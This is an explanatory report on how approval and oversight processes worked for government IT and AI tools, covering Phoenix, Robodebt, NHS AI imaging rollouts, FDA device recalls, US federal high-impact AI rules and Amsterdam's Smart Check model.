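The department had set up 11 committees around the Phoenix project. The executives or people who reported to them chaired ten, and the executives themselves passed the other committee's advice to the deputy minister. Internal auditors had intended to audit Phoenix four times but never did. The Auditor General found no document recording the decision to launch.

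Phoenix also violated government policies on security, privacy and accessibility. The executives knew about high security risks that they did not expect to address until December 2016. A preliminary privacy assessment in 2012 had found four high risks, and the department never completed the final assessment. If the privacy team had held a veto, as hospital privacy teams often do in practice, it could have delayed the launch over privacy. The delay would have benefited employees even though the team had not spotted the faults in their pay.

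Refusal in February 2016 would also have been expensive. The department had already moved pay work from 46 departments and agencies to one office, and it argued that it lacked the money and staff to keep the old system running. Refusal would have cost much less in 2012, when the executives began removing functions.

### A legal warning that disappeared between two departments

Australia's welfare law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took the annual income that employers had reported and spread it evenly over the year. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year and hidden those earnings while on benefits. Unless the student could prove otherwise, the department would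 demand repayment.

The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* traces how the two departments handled the legal question, as does the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), whose overview the Tasmanian Times reprinted.

| Date | Step | Legal warning |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Human Services sets out the idea in an internal minute | None |
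| November 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise on the idea | Averaging does not accord with the law |
| 16 January 2015 | Human Services briefs its minister | The law may have to change |
| 12 February 2015 | Human Services sends a minute to both ministers | The law would have to change |
| 20 February 2015 | The social services minister, Scott Morrison, signs the minute | The two departments are to work on the change |
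| 3 March 2015 | Officials have drafted the budget proposal | The draft omits averaging and states that no new law is needed |
| 25 March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the proposal | None |

A former Social Services director told the commission that the lawyers' advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS News, while one of the lawyers said that the department had not shared it with Human Services. The conclusion still reached the February minute, which stated that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative", as *Justice for Robodebt* records. The draft proposal, 11 days after the minister's signature, no longer included the warning.

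The Royal Commission thought that no one closely involved could credibly have believed that averaging had been dropped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) places more of the blame on one person. It found that a general manager at Human Services had deliberately told two Social Services officers that the scheme would not use averaging, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It also blamed a rushed timetable and the failure to involve Human Services' own lawyers properly.

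The anti-corruption commission concluded that Morrison had not acted corruptly. The scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and the cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members worked from short summaries and seldom looked at the attachments. They relied on department heads, who had signed to confirm that each proposal, including its answer on whether it needed a new law, met the requirements.

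Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016 without having properly evaluated the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 it had calculated debts from averaged income for 99,404 people.

Later checks also failed to stop the scheme. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made it harder to stop. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but Human Services continued the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish those decisions. In August 2018 a law firm's draft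 advice also rejected averaging, but nobody finalised it.

The government changed course only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 against averaging. In 2020 it promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

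### A missing veto and a missing document

Phoenix's managers had ample evidence that it was not ready, but nobody independent of them had both that evidence and the power to act on it. With Robodebt, two ministers, two department heads and a cabinet committee could each have objected, but the proposal they approved no longer mentioned the problem. Social Services' lawyers had found the problem when someone asked them to look, so this was not strictly a gap risk. The risk returned when the lawyers' answer was reduced to one line on a checklist.

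More signatures would have helped in Canada only if the signatories could see the test results and the Gartner report. The Auditor General asked for independent reviews before each major decision, with the conclusions going to the deputy minister. These reviews would give one official better information without adding a veto.

An extra reviewer who read the same checklist would also have approved Australia's Robodebt proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law accompany it to other agencies and ministers, and that the two departments disclose legal advice to each other wherever their work overlapped. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had adopted the budget recommendations. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in its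 original form.

A hospital could apply the same rule to a letter-drafting tool by passing on each team's full assessment, including its conditions, instead of a line that reads "privacy: approved". This would not stop deliberate deception, which only someone who inspects the system itself is likely to find.

Both governments also passed up a realistic test. Canada cancelled its pilot, and Australia ran pilots without evaluating them properly. A reviewer with a veto could have insisted on seeing pilot results before signing off.

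### The projects that auditors do not see

Public inquiries usually investigate failures, so ignored warnings may look more predictive than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects fail, and that officials had warned about 18 of those but also about 40 of the 80 that succeeded. An auditor who studied only the failures would find warnings in 90% of them and might recommend stopping every project that attracts one. That policy would stop 18 projects that would have failed and 40 that would have succeeded. These figures are invented, and finding the real ones would require examining successful projects too.

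There is even less evidence about sound projects that reviewers wrongly stopped. The seven UK projects that closed early were 3% or 4% of the portfolio. NISTA does not explain each closure or report whether a review led to it. It has promised an exit review for every project that leaves the portfolio, which could at least record the reasons. To judge whether a closure was a mistake, researchers would need to compare its results with those of a similar project that another department or country continued.

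## What happened when AI tools met the gates in NHS hospitals

When two hospitals review different AI products, a difference in speed may come from the products or the hospitals. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by studying a single product at five NHS hospitals in England and Wales. Another study followed the rollout of chest imaging tools to 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Both studies are good evidence of delay and of differences between hospitals, but neither measured harm to patients, so they cannot show whether the gates made the approved tools safer.

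### One fracture tool in five hospitals

The product, Nanox AI's HealthVCF, looks for broken vertebrae on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It flags any vertebra that has lost more than a quarter of its height, and a trained clinician then checks the alert. Audits found that radiologists' reports leave out about half of these fractures. A hospital waiting for the tool therefore keeps missing fractures it might have treated, although nobody counted how many.

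The five hospitals had more help than most. A grant paid for a lead clinician's time at each one. Oxford, which had used HealthVCF since 2018, gave them its completed data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a map of its approval steps. In the table, "privacy approval" means the hospital had signed off its DPIA.

| Hospital | Documents the privacy process required | Months to privacy approval | Further months to first scan | Total months |
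|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | about 13 | 7 | about 20 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 3 or 4 | 13 | Withdrew | – |
| E | 6 or 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The 13-month figure for hospital A is approximate. For the other four hospitals, the researchers counted from April 2022, when those hospitals signed the project agreement. Hospital A did not sign until March 2023, when all its documents were ready, so the researchers assumed that it had also started in April 2022. Counting from its signature would give two months.

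The researchers' table and text disagree about how many documents two hospitals wanted. The table's totals are three for hospital D and six for hospital E, while the text has four and seven. The text is probably right, because its figures add up to 27, as do the table's rows, which show how many hospitals wanted each document. The table's totals add up to only 25.

Hospitals that required more documents did not necessarily take longer to approve the tool. Hospital B required nine and approved it in five months. Hospitals C and E required similar numbers of documents, but C took nearly twice as long as E. Five hospitals are too few to show that extra documents speed up approval, and the time was probably spent on other things. Each hospital had only one contact for privacy questions, often with nobody to cover holidays or sickness.

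A quicker privacy review saves little time if the next team is not ready. Hospital B finished its privacy review about eight months before hospital A, but analysed its first scan only three months earlier. It lost most of its lead during the IT work, because the outside contractor that ran its radiology held up the installation until it had received £20,000. The project had budgeted £6,110 for the server and its set-up. Hospital E's IT staff took six months to answer the first request. At hospital A, the manager of the imaging system set up the server during the privacy review, at no extra cost, which probably helps explain why the hospital analysed its first scan only seven months after the review ended. One hospital would not let any IT work begin until the privacy team had approved the tool.

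The paper mainly gives the applicants' side. Two of its authors worked for Nanox AI, and only one is listed under a data protection department. The researchers worked out the timings afterwards from emails and meeting records, because nobody had planned to measure them.

### What the privacy teams asked

The five hospitals asked for 17 different documents in total. More than half appeared on only one hospital's list, including a firewall request form and a checklist for outside contractors. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a hospital that outsources its radiology has good reason to ask about contractors.

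Other differences are harder to defend. Hospital A's single document, the DPIA, did not address whether the use of patients' data was lawful, how long the data would be kept, or how the hospital would respect patients' rights, although NHS England's template has a section on each. It also listed privacy risks without scoring their severity. Staff may have settled these points elsewhere, but the DPIA was the document that recorded the approval. These omissions are not gap risks, because lawfulness is central to a privacy team's remit. They show that a gate's review can take a long time and still cover its own subject thinly.

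Only hospitals B and E asked for clinical safety documents, such as a safety case and a hazard log. The other three may have handled clinical safety through another team, since the study covers only what the privacy process required.

Several teams worried about where the data went. HealthVCF used a server in Ireland, and services in the United States handled updates and monitoring. Nanox AI removed patients' identifying details before any data left the hospital, but some hospitals delayed approval while they asked for more paperwork about this. Several hospitals had not received a full account of the data's route early on, so the questions were fair. Vijjhalwar and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide a complete map of that route.

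At hospital D, the privacy team spent a year corresponding about whether the project was research or ordinary care. The hospital's head of research helped settle that, and the hospital signed off its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in May 2023. But the privacy team also raised indemnity (who would pay if something went wrong) and procurement, which no other hospital's privacy team had done, and the team was unsure when the IT work would happen. The hospital and the project team agreed that the hospital should withdraw. Its lead clinician was the only one of the five lead clinicians who had introduced an AI tool before.

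Unresolved questions stopped the project at hospital D without anyone having to veto it. Hospital E had a similar worry about clinical liability, but there the Oxford team registered the project with the NHS body that handles negligence claims, and the privacy review went ahead without waiting for an answer. Hospital D may have had good reasons to withdraw, but its withdrawal is the closest case in the study to a false refusal, and nobody followed its patients to find out what they lost.

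### A hundred copies of one scan

HealthVCF depends on a rule in the hospital's imaging system that forwards each relevant scan to the AI server. During set-up at hospital B, the one with nine documents, the rule sent more than 100 copies of the same scan, and the tool analysed them repeatedly and flooded the workstation with alerts. The hospital's imaging staff, the contractor and Nanox AI's engineers spent 12 weeks looking for the cause and did not find it. Nanox AI then wrote a patch for that hospital that allows only one scan per patient per day.

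The fault lay somewhere between the contractor's system and the maker's software, as the argument about gap risk would lead one to expect. The maker's safety case covers the software and the contractor checklist covers the contractor, but neither document describes what happens when the two systems are connected. Staff found the fault by connecting them, so the researchers recommend a compulsory test with real scans before any tool goes live.

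The patch's rule would presumably let only one scan through if a patient had two relevant scans on the same day. This new limitation belongs in the hazard log, but hospital B had approved the privacy documents long before then. This is one case in one hospital, and the study reports no injury from it, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common or dangerous they are.

### Approvals that wait for each other

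Hospital D's year-long argument about research mattered because whether a project counts as research decides who carries the legal risk. Gilbert and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of AI and privacy specialists, explain that when a project counts as research, the sponsoring organisation is responsible for the data and completes a single DPIA covering all sites. When it counts as clinical use or local evaluation, each hospital is responsible and needs its own DPIA. Participants reported that hospitals classify the same work differently, for example when they audit an AI tool already in use. Hospitals also disagree about when data is anonymous enough to fall outside data protection law.

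Participants described deadlocks in which clinical safety approval and the DPIA were each held up until the other was finished. Both sides may have had sensible reasons. A clinical safety officer may want to know how long the tool keeps its data, because staff might need the data to trace an error. A privacy officer may want to know how often the tool is wrong, because the law requires personal data to be accurate. They reach a deadlock when each insists on the other's signed version instead of working from a draft.

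Two teams waiting for each other is worse than a slow sequence, which a hospital can shorten by hiring more reviewers. Neither team is behind with its work, so extra staff and tighter deadlines don't help. The wait lasts until someone with authority over both teams tells one to go first, or until the applicant gives up. A hospital could create the same problem by refusing to start IT work before privacy approval while its privacy team refused to approve without an IT timetable.

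An applicant may not know whom to ask for help. According to the workshop, hospitals broadly agree on which risks to check, but their job titles and committees differ. Approvers also have little reason to sign first. Privacy staff already get more risk than credit for approving a tool, and an officer who signs before a colleague takes on a risk they could have avoided by waiting.

The specialists at the workshop objected to calling privacy staff "blockers". They noted that AI champions often blame the DPIA for delays that come from clinical safety, cyber security or technical checks, and the long waits for IT work in the spine study support this. NHS England has published a standard DPIA template, but few hospitals seemed to use it. Participants expected DPIA forms to keep varying as long as each hospital bears the legal risk itself.

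Some suppliers and research teams had responded by creating a job just to complete and manage DPIAs. A supplier with dozens of hospital customers can afford that more easily than one with two, which supports the argument that long approval chains favour experienced suppliers.

### Chest tools in 66 trusts

In 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to help 66 of England's 124 acute trusts buy AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks. Each network chose one tool for all its trusts, and each trust then put that tool through its own approvals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the networks and draws on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. One of the two missing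 networks had joined late and the other was in serious difficulty, so the study may make the process look a little easier than it was.

The table compares the plan with the three networks that the researchers followed most closely.

| | Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Tool in clinical use | From December 2023 | September to December 2024 | July to December 2024 | January 2025 |

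The first trusts in the programme began using a tool in April or May 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using one, and by June 2025, 43 were.

Much of the delay came before the networks signed contracts. Network 2 signed six months late and went live seven months late. Network 3 signed ten months late and went live thirteen months late, while network 1 signed four months late and went live nine months late. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Imaging networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust and others left each trust to sign its own. The plan was also part of the problem, since it allowed only one month between signing a contract and treating patients.

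The local gates also slowed projects. Many trusts would not or could not process a form that didn't match their own template, so project teams had to rewrite the same information for each trust. Some governance committees met so rarely that finished files waited for the next meeting. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a longer project meeting to go through the hazards, and approval came sooner as a result.

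One hazard review raised a question that a supplier's safety case could not easily have covered, because the answer depended on how the hospital managed its logins. The imaging system did not control access person by person, so reviewers asked how the trust would make sure that only trained staff used the tool. The trust decided to keep a training log. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to maintain in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

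Ethics had less influence. Every network had to consider equity when it chose a tool, but interviewees said this did not generally change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking". One network planned to tell patients directly that AI would examine their scans, some planned posters or leaflets, and two did not plan to tell them at all.

### Two suppliers out of sixteen

Sixteen suppliers competed for contracts in the ten networks. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that one supplier won six networks and another won three, while the tenth was still buying. In *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, the company Harrison.ai names six networks that chose its tool and admits that the work took more evidence and time than anyone had expected.

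Judging by the scores, the winners seem to have been better. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the marks, depending on the network. In most networks the winner ranked first on quality but lower on price, once as low as seventh. Panel members scored the bids separately before they met to agree, which helped stop clinicians from simply picking a supplier they already knew. Picking familiar suppliers is one way a chain might have favoured experienced firms.

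But the panels were judging mostly from documents, and only some networks watched presentations. Members complained of too much technical material and doubted their ability to tell the tools apart. They found that suppliers had done little to adapt their bids to local computer systems, and some wanted to see the tools running on those systems. The resulting "quality" scores partly reflect how well companies write bids.

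Independent evidence was also limited. As the fund was starting, the Royal College of Radiologists noted in draft guidance that NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, had found too little data on chest X-ray AI. NICE wanted access restricted to research or special funding.

Before any panel met, a supplier that wanted to bid had to get onto a national list by giving evidence of its cyber security, its compliance with medical device rules and its capacity to deploy across several NHS sites. The last requirement favoured larger suppliers, because a small company with an excellent tool but only one hospital customer could fail it. The published studies do not report how many suppliers failed to get onto the list or never applied.

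The nine networks did not make independent judgements, because NHS England gave them a template for their specifications and the more experienced networks shared their questions with the others. If the shared questions favoured the wrong qualities, most networks would have made the same mistake.

Some networks handled the overload by asking each panel member to score only the criteria in their own specialty. This probably improved the individual scores, since a radiographer is unlikely to judge a security design well. But fewer people read each bid in full, and a bid could score well on every criterion even if its parts did not fit together. The panels met afterwards to agree on a winner, but discussing scores is a poor substitute for having someone read the whole bid.

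The selection therefore probably reflects both quality and the capacity to comply, but nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two by running all sixteen tools on the same X-rays from patients with known diagnoses. If several losing tools performed as well as the two winners, the process would have selected for something other than quality.

### After the tools went live

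In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (March 2026), three of the researchers describe what happened once the tools were in use. Where they could measure it, the AI moved about 90% of the images that looked highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. Staff and patients were mostly positive. The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the researchers could not determine why. Overall costs were lower than in the period just before the tools arrived, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. The researchers warn that trusts kept incomplete records of their set-up costs.

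A randomised trial separate from the fund tested the same use of AI more strictly, on 93,326 chest X-rays in five English trusts. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, published the main figures. When AI put abnormal X-rays first, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The delay came from later steps, such as waiting for CT and clinic appointments. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that AI should not reorder the queue for X-rays requested by GPs.

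Eight of the ten networks in the fund had planned to use AI to prioritise patients. Their panels scored clinical effectiveness, but the trial reported about two years after they had started choosing tools. The local gates would not have established whether the tools sped up diagnosis either. A clinical safety officer checks whether a tool could hurt someone, so a tool that speeds up one step without speeding up the diagnosis passes.

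In June 2026 the government announced another £20 million to bring the X-ray tools to every English trust by 2029. The announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology proven and reports that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may not describe the same kind of case, and both measure speed, as did the trial's 34-hour figure.

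The evidence could improve as more trusts join, and NICE expects data from the networks to help answer the questions it raised. However, the researchers found many trusts poorly equipped to monitor the tools, and it seems nobody considered this when deciding which sites to fund. *Chest X-ray AI* (2026), a data release from July, counts the X-rays each trust's tool has processed but not the tool's mistakes. One trust also had to stop using its approved tool after the supplier went bankrupt.

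In the trial, the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total. Expert reviewers re-read these and found something that needed action in 6,750. Among the patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the AI had flagged and the radiologist's report had not. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had seen a problem. Few trusts could re-read every disagreement, but a trust that re-read a random sample each month would learn things about its tool that it could not have learned from forms completed before the purchase.

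## What the first AI approvals by government agencies show

In the United States, the FDA decides which AI medical devices companies may sell, and each federal agency decides which AI tools its own staff may use. Both kinds of decision leave public records of what was approved, and the device records also show some of what went wrong later.

### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Nearly all AI devices reach American hospitals through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law on medical devices. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate in the same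 way, by comparison with an older device. A company can therefore often sell an AI tool without testing it prospectively on patients.

The FDA's list held 950 AI devices in November 2024 and more than 1,200 by mid-2025. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 of these devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that none had been done. Very few of the studies were randomised trials.

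*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these, and slow or lost functions caused 44. Companies began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The risk looks smaller when counted by device, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in their first year and 8.2% within five years.

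Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. Both studies cover FDA-authorised devices from much the same years, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the first study's numbers.

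Recalls are an uneven measure of danger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. But staff are also more likely to find a fault in a device that is in hundreds of hospitals, and the analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. A small firm's faulty tool may have too few users for anyone to notice the fault. The study is good evidence that untested devices have more known faults, but it does not measure how many patients those faults hurt.

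After a tool is cleared, a hospital still has to find out how well it reads scans from the hospital's own machines and patients, and how staff will use the results. Ren and Caiani estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the hazard of recall, though their range of 0.97 to 10.7 includes no difference. The hospital must also track faults that appear later. When Lee and colleagues stopped counting, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

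The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that hospital leaders look more closely at clinical testing. This check takes little effort because the FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, and a clinical safety team would be the natural group to do it. A hospital that requires only privacy, security and procurement reviews might buy a device with no clinical study behind it, even if every team did its job.

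### Which uses count as high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its 2024 memo, M-24-10, required extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. On 3 April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, replaced that memo and merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

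OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An official can decide that a particular tool does not meet the definition, but must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact tool. Before deploying it, they must test it and complete an impact assessment. They must also monitor the tool, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public send feedback. A colleague who did not help develop the tool reviews the impact assessment but cannot stop the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, so the process is closer to the FDA's single decision on a drug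 than to a chain of vetoes. The tool's information system also needs an authority to operate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver needs a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

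*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memos and finds that the new one keeps much of the earlier one. However, the new memo no longer requires agencies to notify the public in plain language or let people opt out of some AI decisions. It also lets any uninvolved colleague do the independent review, which used to fall to the chief AI officer or an advisory board. The test for which AI is covered is narrower too. Both memos use the phrase "principal basis", but in 2024 agencies also had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

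### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these (12.3%) as high-impact. A year earlier, 16.5% were in the riskier categories. Part of the drop comes from NASA, whose list grew from 18 uses to 425. NASA says it added research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

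Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most of those entries date from before the deadline. A blank field may mean that nobody did the test or only that nobody reported it.

In April 2026 the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives their answers and the changes to their inventories.

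| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Had one high-impact use and reported no active uses that broke the rules |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring plans and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and listed no appeal process for the other two |
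| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for the one it had deployed |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The agencies' own records support the dates in these reports. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes one file dated 7 April, four days after the deadline, and another dated 4 May. GAO (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirement had been developing since 2020. But a late inventory is weak evidence that an agency broke the rule, because the memo required agencies to document the practices by 3 April and be prepared to report them to OMB. The five departments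 with no public update may have had their documents ready, and outsiders could not check.

The evidence against the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is stronger because its own inventory listed unfinished work. In January, DHS had 51 active high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers had used since May 2025 to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard entries in July, three months after the deadline. The public record does not show which safeguards existed in between.

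FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes other changes in the July version. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a tool for identifying travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had already completed. ICE moved a licence plate reader, in use since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and cleared its safeguard entries too. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs and the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS may have retired these tools because they could not meet the rules, or because they did not work. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's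 minimal standards.

### Relabelling instead of waivers

Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. At DHS the numbers were nearly equal, at 46 and 51. By contrast, FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In the example it described, the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool did not need a waiver because the department did not class it as high-impact.

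Agencies have a reason to prefer relabelling a tool to using a waiver. An official who relabels a tool must justify the decision once and then does not have to follow any of the seven practices, while a waiver usually removes one practice and needs renewing every year.

Many of the 110 decisions may be correct. The difficult cases resemble ELITE, a tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it supplies only cleaned-up address data, which DHS does not consider a principal basis for action. But an officer given the wrong address may still go to the wrong home. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

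Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, most (175) kept a high-impact label after the memo changed, while 32 lost it. Eight others gained it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was the "principal basis" test.

In August 2026, the federal personnel office applied that test to hiring and advised agencies that using AI to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. The office argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work has their own justification for the decision. That holds only if officials do the review. In the Sydney children's hospital, nurses did the required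 independent checks on only 1% of doses. An agency that relies on this argument no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that might reveal whether its officials are doing the review.

### Tools that the safeguards missed

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in more safeguard entries than any other agency in the table, but its inspector general found a risk in tools those entries did not cover. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined chatbots that VA clinicians use for patient care and notes. The department had not classed these chatbots as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). It therefore did not have to apply the seven practices to them.

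The department's AI leaders had prioritized quick access to the chatbots over "safeguards deemed impractical" and compared them to a search engine, FedScoop reports. They had also not coordinated effectively with the department's own patient safety centre. In an earlier memorandum, VA OIG had found no formal process for reporting and tracking the risks of these tools. This is close to a pure gap risk, since the department employed patient safety staff but its process did not bring them in. The inspectors described a potential danger and did not count injuries. The department fully accepted two of their recommendations and accepted in principle a third, to review how it oversees the chatbots.

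The label also affects how much the public can learn about a tool. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually, while some agencies put common commercial products, including chatbots, on a separate list. Even correct labels would leave some risks unaddressed. GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance does not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts identified.

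The SBA, which backs loans to small firms, had reported no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had also left a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general thought this use was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model might flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud against government services.

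### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam took far more care over a similar model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and picked out those that deserved a closer look for errors or fraud. The city hoped that it would be fairer than caseworkers' judgement and lead to fewer needless investigations. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025.

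The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. When tests showed that it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, they reweighted the training data until the gap had largely closed. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the work, and the city approved a live pilot. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the project but could only advise.

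In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 new applications. It was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It was also no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped the model that November, after spending about €500,000.

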